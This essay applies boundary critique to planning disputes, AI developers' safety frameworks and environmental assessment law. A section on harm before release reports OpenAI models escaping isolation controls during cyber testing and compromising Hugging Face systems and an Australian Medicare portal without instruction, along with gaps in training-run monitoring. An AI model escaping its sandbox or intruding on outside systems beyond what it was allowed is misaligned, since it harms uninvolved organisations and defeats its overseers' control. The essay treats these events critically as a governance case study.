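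A method that relies on argument can also exclude people. Midgley mentions people with severe learning disabilities, most of whom could not contribute usefully to such an abstract debate even with help, and people too shy to persist with a point. They might find a meeting about the twelve questions coercive.

His remedy is to treat campaigning and political action as part of the work. If the energy company won't talk, the residents can try to change the law or the council until the company has to. Ulrich's questions can help them decide what they want before they start, but don't replace the campaigning.

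Jackson, Flood and others add that the questions cover the ideas in a plan but not the material conditions that make some ideas prevail. Suppose the energy company already employs half the town. Residents asked whose interests the power station serves may sincerely answer "ours" because they can't imagine earning a living any other way. The company's hold over the town would then go unexamined.

Ulrich's questions about resources and decision-makers do point towards that hold, and in Botswana they led Reynolds to ask who controlled the land. But he also needed data on fencing and poverty, which a list of questions can't provide. Ulrich seems to have accepted the general demand, since Smith and Midgley recount that he and Flood argued in 1990 for a critical theory that would take account of inequalities built into the economy.

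### A method only for coercion?

Flood and Jackson nevertheless chose CSH as the method for dealing with coercion. In 1991 they published Total Systems Intervention, a procedure for choosing among systems methods. Its users first describe their organisation through metaphors, such as a machine, a brain or a prison, to identify what is troubling them. They then use a grid to choose a method, and finally apply it.

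The grid classifies situations by how complex they are and by how the participants get on. CSH's place in the grid depends more on the second.

| Participants | Recommended methods | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agree about the problem | Quantitative modelling | A model is useful to people who agree on the question it answers |
| Disagree openly | Structured debate, as in SSM | Discussion can help them to understand one another |
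| Cannot voice their disagreement | CSH | Ordinary debate would favour the dominant view, so somebody has to challenge it |

Somebody has to decide which row applies, and Midgley objected that if practitioners keep boundary critique for coercive situations, whoever describes the problem can hide the coercion. For example, a factory director might tell a consultant that everybody agrees the problem is low output, so the consultant picks the first row and builds a model of the production line. The night shift workers think the problem is dangerous machinery but have learned not to mention it, and the director can't tell their silence from agreement.

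Ulrich (2003), in *Beyond methodology choice*, argued that boundary critique is "constitutive of all critical inquiry and practice", so nobody should subordinate it to a choice among methods. A buyer who picks the standard formula for order size, for example, has drawn a boundary before the calculation starts.

Tsoukas (1993), in *The road to emancipation*, attacked Total Systems Intervention as logically contradictory, methodologically weak and incoherent in practice. He thought it mixed methods with no reflection on how they fit together. This is a real difficulty, because users of hard and soft methods disagree about what a system is. Supporters of the grid said that it stood above such differences, but Midgley doubts that anyone can take a position above them.

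Midgley's own approach, systemic intervention, still draws on a range of methods, but practitioners begin every project with boundary critique and reinterpret the methods they borrow in light of their own assumptions. He also insists that boundary critique is never enough alone. For example, a consultant who discovers that night-shift workers are afraid of the machines still needs some way to make the machines safer.

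Midgley and Ulrich therefore agree that boundary critique belongs in every inquiry. They differ over what else a competent practitioner most needs. Ulrich emphasises a framework for argument, and Midgley a wide choice of methods. Without argument, the factory may never put the machines on the agenda, but it needs other methods to repair them. The dispute continued, and Mingers (2005) contributed to it in *'More dangerous than an unanswered question is an unquestioned answer'*, whose subtitle calls it "the Ulrich debate".

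### Who chooses the people who choose?

If every inquiry should include boundary critique, somebody has to decide who takes part in the critique. Ulrich concedes that this decision is another boundary judgment, and it seems to need its own discussion, with participants whom somebody else has chosen.

This logical puzzle has practical consequences, as some invented figures for the power station illustrate. Suppose 4,000 adults live within 10 kilometres of the site, and 2,600 of them want the jobs. Another 36,000 live between 10 and 30 kilometres away, and 14,000 of them are in favour. If only the nearer group votes, they approve the power station by 65 per cent. If everyone within 30 kilometres votes, they reject it, because only 16,600 out of 40,000, or 41.5 per cent, support it.

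The organisers could first hold a vote on who should vote. But the nearer group may decide to keep the matter to itself, while the larger group may decide that all 40,000 should have a say. Each vote would then confirm the boundary it started with. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. In *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, Arrhenius quotes F. G. Whelan's conclusion that democratic theory cannot resolve such disputes, because a method for making group decisions presupposes a group.

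A defender can reply that a starting boundary doesn't need a perfect justification if people can correct it later, and Ulrich wants boundaries to stay open to question. Someone who lives 25 kilometres away can ask why the circle stops at 10. Facts can also help: if the wind could carry a leak that far, the 10-kilometre circle leaves out people whom the power station endangers, no matter how the residents inside it vote. But no measurement can establish how small a risk has to be before the organisers may ignore it.

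Correction works only for people who hear about the inquiry and can object. People who will inherit the waste in 300 years can't do either, so somebody has to think of them, and choosing who speaks for them starts the regress again.

The regress is most serious for Ulrich's ideal of agreement between the involved and the affected. According to Midgley, Ulrich criticised Habermas's ideal discussion as utopian because it would have to include every citizen of the world, present and future. The same criticism applies, on a smaller scale, to agreement among the affected. Nobody can be sure that everyone affected has agreed without first deciding who is affected, and some of those people may dispute that decision.

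### Two honest boundaries and no way to rank them

Suppose both sides at the inquiry disclose everything. The supporters count jobs and carbon emissions over forty years. The opponents count the risk of accidents, and they count the waste for as long as it stays dangerous. Both positions are consistent and neither contains a factual error. Ulrich's questions expose the disagreement, but they provide no rule for choosing between the two positions.

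Ulrich treats the choice as a matter of legitimacy and leaves it to democratic institutions. But a national parliament, a county council and a local referendum could all count as democratic and still reach different decisions. To choose among them, we would need a criterion for which institution is legitimate for this decision, and the twelve questions don't provide one.

Ulrich did offer a test of moral judgments, which he took from Kant and Habermas. People should look for judgments they could apply to everyone, because this forces them to think beyond their own group. According to Smith and Midgley, Ulrich let a judgment count as universal if everybody who drew the same boundary would accept it. This might settle a quarrel among the supporters, but it can't settle one between supporters and opponents, who draw different boundaries.

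Midgley rejects universal moral judgments, since even "killing is wrong" needs exceptions such as self-defence. He also criticised the British immigration law of 2000, which supposedly rested on a universal right not to be separated from loved ones but admitted only one spouse, who had to be of a different gender. He thinks planners should treat the scope of any moral principle as a boundary judgment and justify it to the people it affects.

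He denies that this makes all values equally acceptable. If a few people insist on a right to steal, others may have to stop them. But he has found that such deadlocks are less common when people genuinely try to meet everyone's needs. In one British project, he worked with people with mental health problems whom the authorities had recently detained. He expected some of them to oppose all forced detention, but none did. None wanted it in every case either, and they wanted to work out when it would be justified.

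These participants had agreed to help plan reforms, so others who had been through detention might have been less accommodating. Still, the discussion narrowed a dispute that no general principle would have settled.

The objection holds, but it also applies to other methods. The Haydon Bridge evaluation produced a definite ratio of 1.2 only because somebody had already decided what to count. Boundary critique can eliminate some boundaries, such as those that depend on a false forecast or that nobody will defend in front of the people who lose out. People have to choose among the rest on moral, legal or political grounds.

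### Can critique crowd out action?

If people can always question a boundary, they may never act on one. Ramsés Fuenmayor and his colleagues came close to making this a principle when they rejected all accommodations. In 1992 Jackson objected that their position paralyses action. People who disagree have no consensus to act on, and under this theory they may not act on a compromise either. That leaves only coercion, which is a problem for a theory of emancipation.

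Smith and Midgley use the British philosopher Gillian Rose's idea of a "broken middle" to explain how people can keep both critique and accommodation. A broken middle lies between two ideas that depend on each other but never merge, such as law and ethics. People use ethics to find injustices in the law, but no law can foresee every case, so the gap between the two never closes. Similarly, an accommodation lets people stop arguing and act, while later criticism keeps it from becoming permanent by default.

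Smith and Midgley support this with a dispute about drought. Farmers, thinking of their businesses, families and local jobs, wanted a dam to store water. Other people cared about wildlife, kayaking, fishing and birdwatching. The researchers helped everyone compare the options using criteria that covered all these concerns, and the resulting strategy included a dam among other measures. The council later consulted the public on this strategy and on an alternative designed without such participation, and all the objections were to the alternative.

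In this case, a wider boundary seems to have made it easier to act. But the consultation doesn't show which strategy would work better in a drought, and people who had helped write the first strategy had little reason to object to it.

The evidence that too much critique prevents action is weaker. In the United States, Midgley and colleagues used Ulrich's questions to explore how to govern the use of antibiotics and similar substances on farms. Beef farmers, dairy farmers, public health professionals and consumer advocates distrusted one another, so each group met separately. The researchers planned to bring them together later and to involve industry bodies and the agriculture department, but Covid-19 ended the meetings. The researchers finished the analysis themselves and circulated a report, but nobody had acted on it by the time Smith and Midgley wrote.

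They present this as a case in which critique outweighed accommodation, though they admit this was accidental. The pandemic prevented action, not the critique, so the case shows instead that a good analysis may achieve nothing if the people who could act on it never meet.

Ulrich avoids the theoretical version of the charge because he always held that critique needs boundaries. But his questions come with no rule for when to stop asking them, and a team could spend its whole budget on ideal maps. It could reduce that risk by setting one date for the decision and another for reviewing the boundary.

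### Does critique need a foundation?

A more philosophical complaint is that nobody has explained why people should engage in critique at all. In 1982 Jackson wrote that Habermas "recognises" that the social world escapes our control and constrains us. Checkland objected to the verb because people can recognise only what is true, and this might only be Habermas's belief. Jackson replied by stating his own view of society.

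Georgiou (2001), in *The Ontological Status of Critique*, argues that this left Checkland's question unanswered. In Georgiou's view, arguments about institutional power or stakeholders' interests illustrate why critique is useful but don't show that it is necessary. Critical systems thinkers will have to keep defending critique until somebody shows that it is part of what human beings are.

Georgiou finds the missing argument in Sartre. The world resists us, but only in relation to aims we have set. A cliff is an obstacle to someone who wants to reach the top, but may be a pleasant view to someone who doesn't. Because we set our aims, we can question them. According to Georgiou, we never wholly escape dogmatism or the limits of our reasoning, but we become freer as we realise that critique is unavoidable and stop trying to evade it.

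This would not get the residents a hearing. The head of the energy company could fully agree with Sartre, regularly question his own aims, and still refuse to tell the residents what the safety study left out. To show that he owes them an answer, we need a moral premise, which a theory of consciousness doesn't provide.

Ulrich's 2003 paper has a more useful starting point because it bases the emancipatory side of his approach on the requirements of discourse rather than on the practitioner's own commitments. Planners who tell people that a power station will be an improvement are asking them to accept a claim, so it is fair to ask "an improvement for whom?" This reasoning applies to anyone who claims to be right, but it doesn't apply to a ruler who gives orders without claiming they are right.

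People can also use the questions without settling any of this. HomeSound's developers, for example, learned that their device might make older people less independent, and they understood why that mattered without relying on Sartre's philosophy.

### Refutations and limits

None of these objections refutes the observation that every plan rests on judgments about what to count, and that these judgments can hurt people. To refute it, a critic would have to show that facts or expertise alone can determine what matters. Boundary critique could still be useless, if exposing boundaries rarely changes anything, or harmful, if companies use it to delay regulation more often than residents use it to defend themselves. The evidence is too limited to rule out either.

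Two objections do refute stronger claims about boundary critique. Because of the regress, nobody can prove a boundary legitimate by saying that everyone affected agreed to it. Because powerful people can close a debate, CSH cannot be the method for dealing with coercion. The claim that it is came more from Flood and Jackson than from Ulrich.

Boundary critique gives no verdict and can lead to paralysis, which limits what its users can promise. The residents' group can say that the safety study left out the waste and that people not yet born will have to live with it, but not that Ulrich's questions prove the power station should not go ahead. Georgiou's objection doesn't reduce what the group can say, because the study left out the waste whatever the philosophical status of critique.

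## Could AI developers leave inconvenient harms outside a safety case?

The residents near the power station could point out that the waste was missing because everybody knows reactors produce it. Outsiders know far less about an unreleased AI model. Most of what they learn about its dangers comes from the company that built it, and that company also decides which dangers its safety argument has to cover.

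OpenAI sets out many of these decisions in two documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its own policy on the most serious risks from its models, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. These documents largely determine what an argument about a model's safety must address, though neither is a safety case for a particular model. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also included safety cases in their frameworks, and they may draw the assurance boundary elsewhere.

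### Six choices that set the boundary

A developer has to choose which kinds of harm to consider. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three areas of ability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It also sets a minimum of "severe harm", defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The Frontier Governance Framework has a lower threshold, which includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs more than $1 billion. If terrorists used a model to kill 200 people, the attack would meet this lower threshold but not the one in the Preparedness Framework.

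The words "single incident" also affect who is counted. Suppose a chatbot's bad medical advice contributes to 500 deaths, one at a time. The total is ten times the threshold, but no incident comes near it. OpenAI could still count these deaths, because it gives the threshold only as an example of severe harm. But bad advice fits none of the four categories in that framework (cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control).

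Developers also choose which stages of a model's life a framework covers. OpenAI applies the Frontier Governance Framework to models it has released, and "in some cases" to models it uses internally. The Preparedness Framework starts earlier, covering every leading model that OpenAI plans to release, major agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that only its staff use, and some models still in development if forecasts suggest they could be dangerous.

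Developers must also decide whether to assess a component or the whole service. In *We need better images of AI and better conversations about AI*, Steen, Timan and colleagues (2024) complain that people call an algorithm "98% accurate" without looking at the organisation that uses it. Suppose a benefits office checks 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, with software that is right about 98 per cent of honest claims and 98 per cent of fraudulent ones. It flags 980 fraudulent claims and 1,980 honest ones. The harm to the honest claimants depends on what the office does next, which the accuracy figure doesn't measure. They lose a few minutes if the office telephones everyone flagged, but some of them can't pay the rent if it stops their payments.

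A similar question arises with fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular use. OpenAI ordinarily requires no further safety measures for them if the original model was below the danger threshold and nobody has reason to expect a large jump in ability. Fortune (2025) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who was glad to see the framework updated but criticized the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models.

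Developers also choose whose misuse to count. OpenAI plans separate safeguards against malicious users and against misaligned models, which cause harm by acting against their developer's intentions. Neither set is aimed at a careless user who trusts a wrong answer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that cyber ability is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI lists widening that requirement as a possible response if models learn to pursue long tasks without direction.

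The last choice, the comparison baseline, can make the same model look much more or less dangerous. Suppose a novice with 2021 tools has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a weapon. Rival models already on sale raise this to 4 in 1,000, and a new model would raise it to 5. The new model makes the novice five times as likely to succeed as in 2021, but only 25% more likely than with the rival models. OpenAI measures how much its models help with biological and chemical weapons against a baseline of 2021 tools. But it may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. It would first have to judge that relaxing them did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Without conditions like these, each developer could truthfully say that its model added only a little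 risk, while the total risk kept rising.

### Persuasion comes off the list

The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories. The April 2025 version removed it. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle persuasion by other means, including the Model Spec (its published rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations.

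OpenAI gave two reasons in the framework itself. It argued that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and pointed to its work on standards and state laws for showing where online content comes from. It also said that persuasion did not meet the criteria for a tracked category. There are five:

- Plausible: somebody can identify how advanced AI would lead to the harm.
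- Measurable: tests can track the ability that makes the harm possible.
- Severe: the harm could reach the framework's threshold.
- Net new: people could not already cause it in this way, at this scale or cost, with tools such as those of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly put it right.

OpenAI did not say which of these criteria persuasion fails, though it referred to its definition of severe harm. We can try the criteria on an invented case in which a campaigner uses a model to hold 200,000 private conversations and changes the result of a close election by talking people out of voting. The harm is plausible, and the scale and low cost may be new. But nobody dies, and nobody can easily put a price on a lost vote, so the campaign might never count as severe. The Haydon Bridge ratio left out unpriced effects for much the same reason.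 Whether the harm is irremediable might depend on whether a court would order another election.

OpenAI introduced the criteria in the same version that removed persuasion, so readers can't assume it set the criteria independently of that decision. But nuclear and radiological weapons also lost their tracked status in that version, and few people would call those harms mild. OpenAI also says Meta's Frontier AI Framework partly informed the criteria, which makes it less likely that OpenAI wrote them just to remove persuasion.

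OpenAI treated nuclear and persuasion risks differently, however. It made nuclear and radiological ability a "research category", which commits it to developing threat models and working towards better tests. It made no such commitment on persuasion within the framework, although it said it would continue to study its models' persuasive abilities.

Part of the subject returned in May 2026 under a new name, "harmful manipulation", as one of four categories in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. The category includes influence operations and election interference. It has no tiers, whereas each of the other three categories has three tiers of increasing danger, though most of those for loss of control are provisional. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing before it.

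This did not put persuasion back in the company's own policy. When it published the new document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, an assessment of its new Astra model, still linked to the April 2025 announcement. OpenAI therefore counts manipulation as a systemic risk for legal purposes, but neither document says how capable of manipulation a model must be before OpenAI would withhold it.

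OpenAI may be right about monitoring, because an influence operation needs accounts, an audience and weeks of posting, which a laboratory test can't easily reproduce. But monitoring finds a campaign only after it has begun, which may be after the election it was meant to influence.

### Harm before release

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models harmed organisations that had never agreed to take part in a test. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes one case, in which the company had reduced its models' safeguards to test their hacking ability. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had instructed them to target it.

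After that July incident, OpenAI reviewed its earlier training and evaluation activity and found another. On 18 June, one of its models had entered a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reconstructs what happened from press reports and OpenAI's own account. The model found a way to make the server run instructions sent through its public reporting page, without a password. It reached four government systems in all. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model accessed non-public as well as public files.

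OpenAI found the activity in mid-August and notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. Agency staff read it the next day but didn't contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. OpenAI later said it had wanted to finish its investigation first, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

A safety case that covered the model only from its release would have missed both incidents. It might show, with entirely correct test results, that paying customers could not make the model attack a government website. But the agency that ran the Medicare site was not a customer, and it was exposed whether or not OpenAI ever sold the model.

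The Preparedness Framework covered more than released models, and in 2025 OpenAI had partly foreseen the danger. The framework warned that a model with strong hacking skills might bypass sandboxing, which means running a program in an isolated environment. But it described the harm as OpenAI losing its ability to track and control other risks, and did not mention the owner of an outside server. For models with that level of skill, it required safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment", a phrase that doesn't obviously include a training run or a test.

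OpenAI had a reason for concentrating on release. It wrote that until 2025 its models' limitations had made it confident that they were safe to deploy, and a model that can't break into a well-defended server can't do so during training either. That reasoning stops holding when the models improve, and outsiders had already argued for managing risk before release. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (2025)*, published that February, recommended managing risk throughout a system's life and doing much of the work before the final training run.

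OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that its monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which a model used tools. The company had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused one kind of training for two weeks, isolated its research systems more strictly and extended the monitoring. It now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying, whereas the Medicare intrusion went unnoticed for about two months. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers, so widening this boundary took substantial computing power.

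In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release.

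Even if a safety case covered training, it could still exclude the Medicare intrusion. The intrusion killed nobody, and nothing suggests that it cost anyone a billion dollars. A developer could examine every stage of a model's life, apply the severity threshold, and correctly conclude that this kind of event was too small to count. The developer could include it as a warning of something worse, but the safety case would then address harm to future victims, not to the agency whose files the model opened.

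### Twelve questions for one framework

Ulrich's boundary questions can show which other people a safety argument omits. The table applies the "is" form of these questions to the Frontier Governance Framework. A report on a particular model might answer more of them.

| Question | OpenAI's answer | Where the framework is silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Beneficiary | Humanity and society in general | Who gains most, and who bears the risk |
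| 2. Purpose | To manage systemic risks and meet legal duties | |
| 3. Measure of improvement | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable, judged partly by tiers | Any tier for manipulation |
| 4. Decision-maker | Senior staff propose changes, the legal department decides which are necessary, and board members oversee the important ones | |
| 5. Resources | Tests, safeguards, security and the power to withhold a model | |
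| 6. Decision environment | The law, and new techniques that draw more ability out of a model | What rival developers release |
| 7. Expert | OpenAI's staff, and outside specialists it "may" consult | When it must consult them |
| 8. Expertise | Model tests, threat scenarios, research, market analysis, reports of incidents | What people with experience of a harm could add to the choice of tests |
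| 9. Guarantor | Tests, safety margins, outside evaluation, monitoring after release | |
| 10. Witness | None | Who speaks for people the models affect but OpenAI doesn't consult |
| 11. Emancipation | Users and others can report incidents | How they could dispute the choice of harms |
| 12. Worldview | Advanced AI brings great benefits and new risks | Which other views get a hearing, and how OpenAI reconciles them |

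OpenAI's answers about power and expertise are fairly full, and some are candid, such as its warning that a single round of testing gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. The largest gaps are in the last three rows, which concern those affected. An Australian official can learn from the framework how to report an incident, but not how to argue that government websites should have been on the list of things to protect.

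Governments might fill in the witness row. OpenAI says that it takes account of feedback from the American government, the European Commission and other agencies where appropriate, and elected governments speak for their citizens. This is a reasonable answer for people in the United States and the European Union, but a weaker one for Australians unless their government is one of the other agencies.

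Someone at the company may have considered the question even if one document doesn't mention it. In November 2026, OpenAI also began letting four outside organisations, including the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research, examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These organisations strengthen the answers about experts and guarantors. They could also become witnesses, but only if their terms let them ask who is missing from the assessment.

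The September guidelines also require someone from another team to look for holes in each safety argument and write a dissent, to which the training team must reply, according to 卜's Chinese-language news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Several senior leaders can each veto the run. If something goes wrong, OpenAI must tell affected third parties as soon as possible. These rules provide a check on weak arguments, but the critic and the leaders all work for OpenAI, and affected third parties hear about the training only after it has harmed them.

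### Why a narrow case can be a good one

Somebody has to set limits on a safety case, or it would never be finished. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* says the system has to be safe enough "in a given operational context". Without that context, the claim means very little. A kitchen knife is safe enough in a kitchen, but no amount of evidence could show that it is safe everywhere.

Evidence is easier to find for a narrow claim. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute have published a template for an "inability argument" about cyberattacks, in which a developer tries to show that a model can't carry out a particular attack. The developer can give the model the tools it would need, have experts help it, and see whether it succeeds. Nobody has an equally clear test for whether a model will have worsened a country's public debate five years from now. If a safety case had to answer both questions,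 weak evidence on the second might obscure strong evidence on the first, or the developer might offer reassuring prose in place of the missing evidence.

Other people may also be better able to prevent the harm. In the benefits example, the office decides whether to telephone people or stop their payments, and a law could require it to telephone first. The company that sells the software can't make that decision. OpenAI's argument that persuasion needs solutions across society is partly of this kind, because no single company can label every false video on the internet.

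A limited claim can also be more honest. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems (2026)* distinguishes direct claims that a system is safe from claims that it is safe only under stated constraints. A hospital learns more from "This model can't help a novice make a known biological weapon" than from "this model is safe", because it can see that nobody has checked the model's advice on drug doses.

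These arguments justify leaving a harm out of one document, but not out of every document. If the developer assumes that the office will deal with wrongly flagged claims, and the office assumes that 98 per cent accuracy means the developer already has, the claimants lose their payments even though both boundaries are defensible.

### How to recognise a convenient exclusion

Nobody can infer a developer's motive from the scope of its safety case. A company might leave out a harm because the evidence looked bad, because nobody thought of the harm, because no test existed, or because another team was working on it. The resulting document could be the same in every case. But we can ask whether an exclusion is defensible without knowing why the company made it.

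One test is whether the developer declares the limit where readers will see it. A company that announces "our model passed its safety tests" and puts the excluded harms in an appendix has technically disclosed them, but a minister who reads only the announcement will think the claim covers more than it does. OpenAI does well on this test for persuasion, because it named the change in its announcement and explained it in the framework.

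It also matters whether somebody else has taken responsibility for what the developer left out. That owner should be named, have some power over the harm, and know that the job is theirs. For persuasion, OpenAI pointed to its own policies and investigations, so the harm still had an owner. But "society" can't own a problem, because there is nobody to contact when the problem gets worse. It would also help to know who inside OpenAI could stop a release because a model was too good at manipulating people.

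The timing of an exclusion provides further evidence, though it is easy to misuse. Suppose a developer says that its chatbot is safe for schools, then finds that it sometimes encourages self-harm in conversations of more than 20 messages. The developer narrows the claim to shorter conversations. If it also makes the chatbot stop at 20 messages, this is ordinary engineering. If pupils can go on chatting, they still face the same risk. An exclusion therefore deserves suspicion when the reason for it appears after a bad result and the product stays the same. A reason that the developer published before running the test is much harder to dismiss.

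This test gives no clear answer on persuasion. OpenAI published its five criteria and the exclusion together, so the publication date doesn't show which came first. To apply the test, an outsider would need to know when OpenAI drafted the criteria and what its persuasion tests showed at the time. Developers could make this easier to check by publishing their rules for excluding harms some months before applying them.

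A developer should also apply its rule consistently. If it leaves manipulation out of the argument because the harm can't be measured, it should also leave out benefits that can't be measured, such as a general promise that AI will enrich public debate. A company that counts vague benefits but only precise harms will nearly always find its product worth releasing. OpenAI has been partly consistent, since it applied the same criteria to nuclear weapons, but it has yet to explain why only one of the two subjects became a research category.

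The gap in OpenAI's monitoring is a different case, because the company widened its boundary after the bad result instead of narrowing a claim to save it. Its stated reason for the gap, that it had monitored the riskiest work first, is sensible, though it gave this reason only in August, after the Hugging Face incident. The gap most clearly fails the test of ownership. If nobody at OpenAI was watching a run that could reach the internet, the risk passed to whoever owned the servers at the other end, and they could take no special precautions because nobody had told them the run existed.

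A company determined to leave out inconvenient harms could still pass all of these tests. It could publish broad exclusions years in advance, declare them prominently, and name an owner for them who has a small budget and no authority to stop a release. An outsider would then have to ask the owner what happened the last time they objected to one.

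## Who can make a risk assessment widen its scope?

An objection is more useful if someone has to answer it. Outside AI, people have had rights of this kind over environmental and chemical risk assessments for decades, but the rights vary considerably. Some objectors can only ask for a wider assessment, while others can get a court to overturn a decision based on a narrow one.

### Objecting before the work starts

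Scoping is the early step at which somebody decides which effects, alternatives and people an assessment will consider. An objection is easiest to act on at this point, because no studies have to be redone.

In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, makes federal agencies report on the significant environmental effects of projects they build, fund or approve. From 1978, government-wide regulations opened scoping to the public. An agency had to announce the project, and anyone could suggest effects or alternatives to study. The agency later published a draft report and had to respond to comments, but it could respond by explaining why it would not study what people had asked for.

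Residents have less say at this stage in England. A developer may ask the council what its environmental statement should cover, and the council must consult certain public bodies before it replies. It doesn't have to consult residents, who can usually comment once the developer has written the statement. The council's reply may not decide what the statement covers. When a company wanted to pump more oil at Horse Hill in Surrey, the county council advised it to consider the warming effect of the oil it would produce. The company counted only emissions from the site, and the council gave permission anyway.

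The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty that binds Britain, the European Union and many of their neighbours, sets minimum rights. People can ask public authorities for environmental information without giving a reason, and should normally get it within a month. They can take part in decisions on large projects such as refineries while "all options are open". The authority must take "due account" of what they say, but doesn't have to agree. People can also challenge the decision in court, and the cost must not be prohibitive. In England, an individual who loses such a case normally pays no more than £5,000 towards the other side's costs.

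The United States never joined the convention, and its own rules have become weaker. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that wrote the government-wide regulations, finished abolishing them with *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). It received more than 108,000 public comments on the removal, according to Eos, and made no changes. According to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*, the procedures that individual agencies have adopted instead generally limit public comment, narrow the effects agencies must study, and make it optional to publish a draft. Public scoping did not end with the regulations, because Congress had written a duty to invite comments into NEPA itself in 2023. But without a draft, people may not discover what an agency left out until it has finished its assessment.

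### Paying people to object

A right to comment is of little use to people who can't afford an engineer. Canada tried to address this in 1974, when the government asked Thomas Berger, a British Columbia judge, to hold an inquiry into a proposed gas pipeline from the Arctic through the Mackenzie Valley and recommend the terms on which a company could build it.

Berger interpreted his task broadly. The government had foreseen in its guidelines that an oil pipeline would follow the gas pipeline along the same corridor, so he considered both pipelines and the extra drilling they would encourage. Someone who assessed each pipeline separately might have found both acceptable.

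He also arranged public money for groups with a distinct interest that nobody else would represent. Each group needed a record of concern for that interest, had to lack the money to argue for it, and had to account for what it spent. Indigenous organisations, environmental groups, northern towns and northern businesses shared about C$1.8 million, so the money did not go only to the pipeline's opponents. All participants, including the pipeline companies and the government, had to list the relevant studies they held so that others could ask to see them.

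Lawyers cross-examined experts at formal hearings in Yellowknife. Berger then took the inquiry to 35 communities, where nearly a thousand people spoke, many in their own languages. They described where they hunted, trapped and fished. Wage statistics recorded almost none of this activity, so the hearings changed Berger's view of what made up the northern economy and how a pipeline might affect it.

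In *Northern Frontier, Northern Homeland* (1977), Berger recommended never building a pipeline across the northern Yukon, and delaying any Mackenzie Valley pipeline for ten years while indigenous peoples settled their land claims. He could compel people to give evidence, but the government didn't have to follow his advice. It did reject the Mackenzie proposal, but the national energy regulator had also rejected it that summer, so we can't be sure how much Berger influenced the result.

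Companies later revived the project, then abandoned it in 2017. By then several indigenous peoples had settled their claims, and an indigenous-owned group had secured the right to up to a third of the pipeline. Anyone who thinks the north needed the income can fairly count the lost decades against the inquiry. But if construction had started in 1977, the people along the route would have had much less to bargain with.

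### Two rulings on oil

Sarah Finch, who lived near Horse Hill, went to court over the emissions the company had left out. The company put emissions from the site at about 141,000 tonnes, but burning the oil would release more than 10 million. Both sides agreed that somebody would inevitably burn the oil and that an established method could estimate the emissions. The law required the council to assess the project's "direct and indirect" effects, so the judges had to decide whether burning the oil was an effect of extracting it.

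In June 2024, the UK Supreme Court ruled by three to two that Surrey County Council should have counted the emissions from burning the extracted oil when it assessed an oil project's environmental effects. According to the court's *Press Summary* (2024), the majority treated this as a question of causation with only one reasonable answer on the agreed facts. The law set no geographical limit, so the council was wrong to consider only emissions from the site itself. All five judges rejected the Court of Appeal's view that one council could reasonably count the emissions from burning the oil and another leave them out.

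The High Court judge who first rejected Finch's claim worried that, if it succeeded, a steelworks would have to account for every car and aircraft containing its steel. The majority replied that the oil was certain to be burned, whereas steel has so many possible uses that a council might reasonably conclude that nobody could make a meaningful estimate of the resulting emissions.

Eleven months later the US Supreme Court considered an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal board that approves railways had written more than 3,600 pages on the railway's environmental effects. An appeals court cancelled the approval because the board had not sufficiently considered the extra drilling in the basin or refining on the Gulf Coast. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, all eight justices who took part voted to reverse that ruling.

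The justices gave different reasons, as the passages in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Supreme Court Narrows Scope of NEPA Review* (2025) show. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, held that judges owe agencies substantial deference on what an assessment covers, and that an agency need study only the project in front of it. He treated drilling and refining as separate projects. Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration* quotes his closing warning that citizens may not use the courts to delay or block one project over the effects of another. Justice Sotomayor, writing for the other three, reasoned more narrowly that the board had no legal power to reject a railway over what other people would do with the oil, so it was not responsible for that harm.

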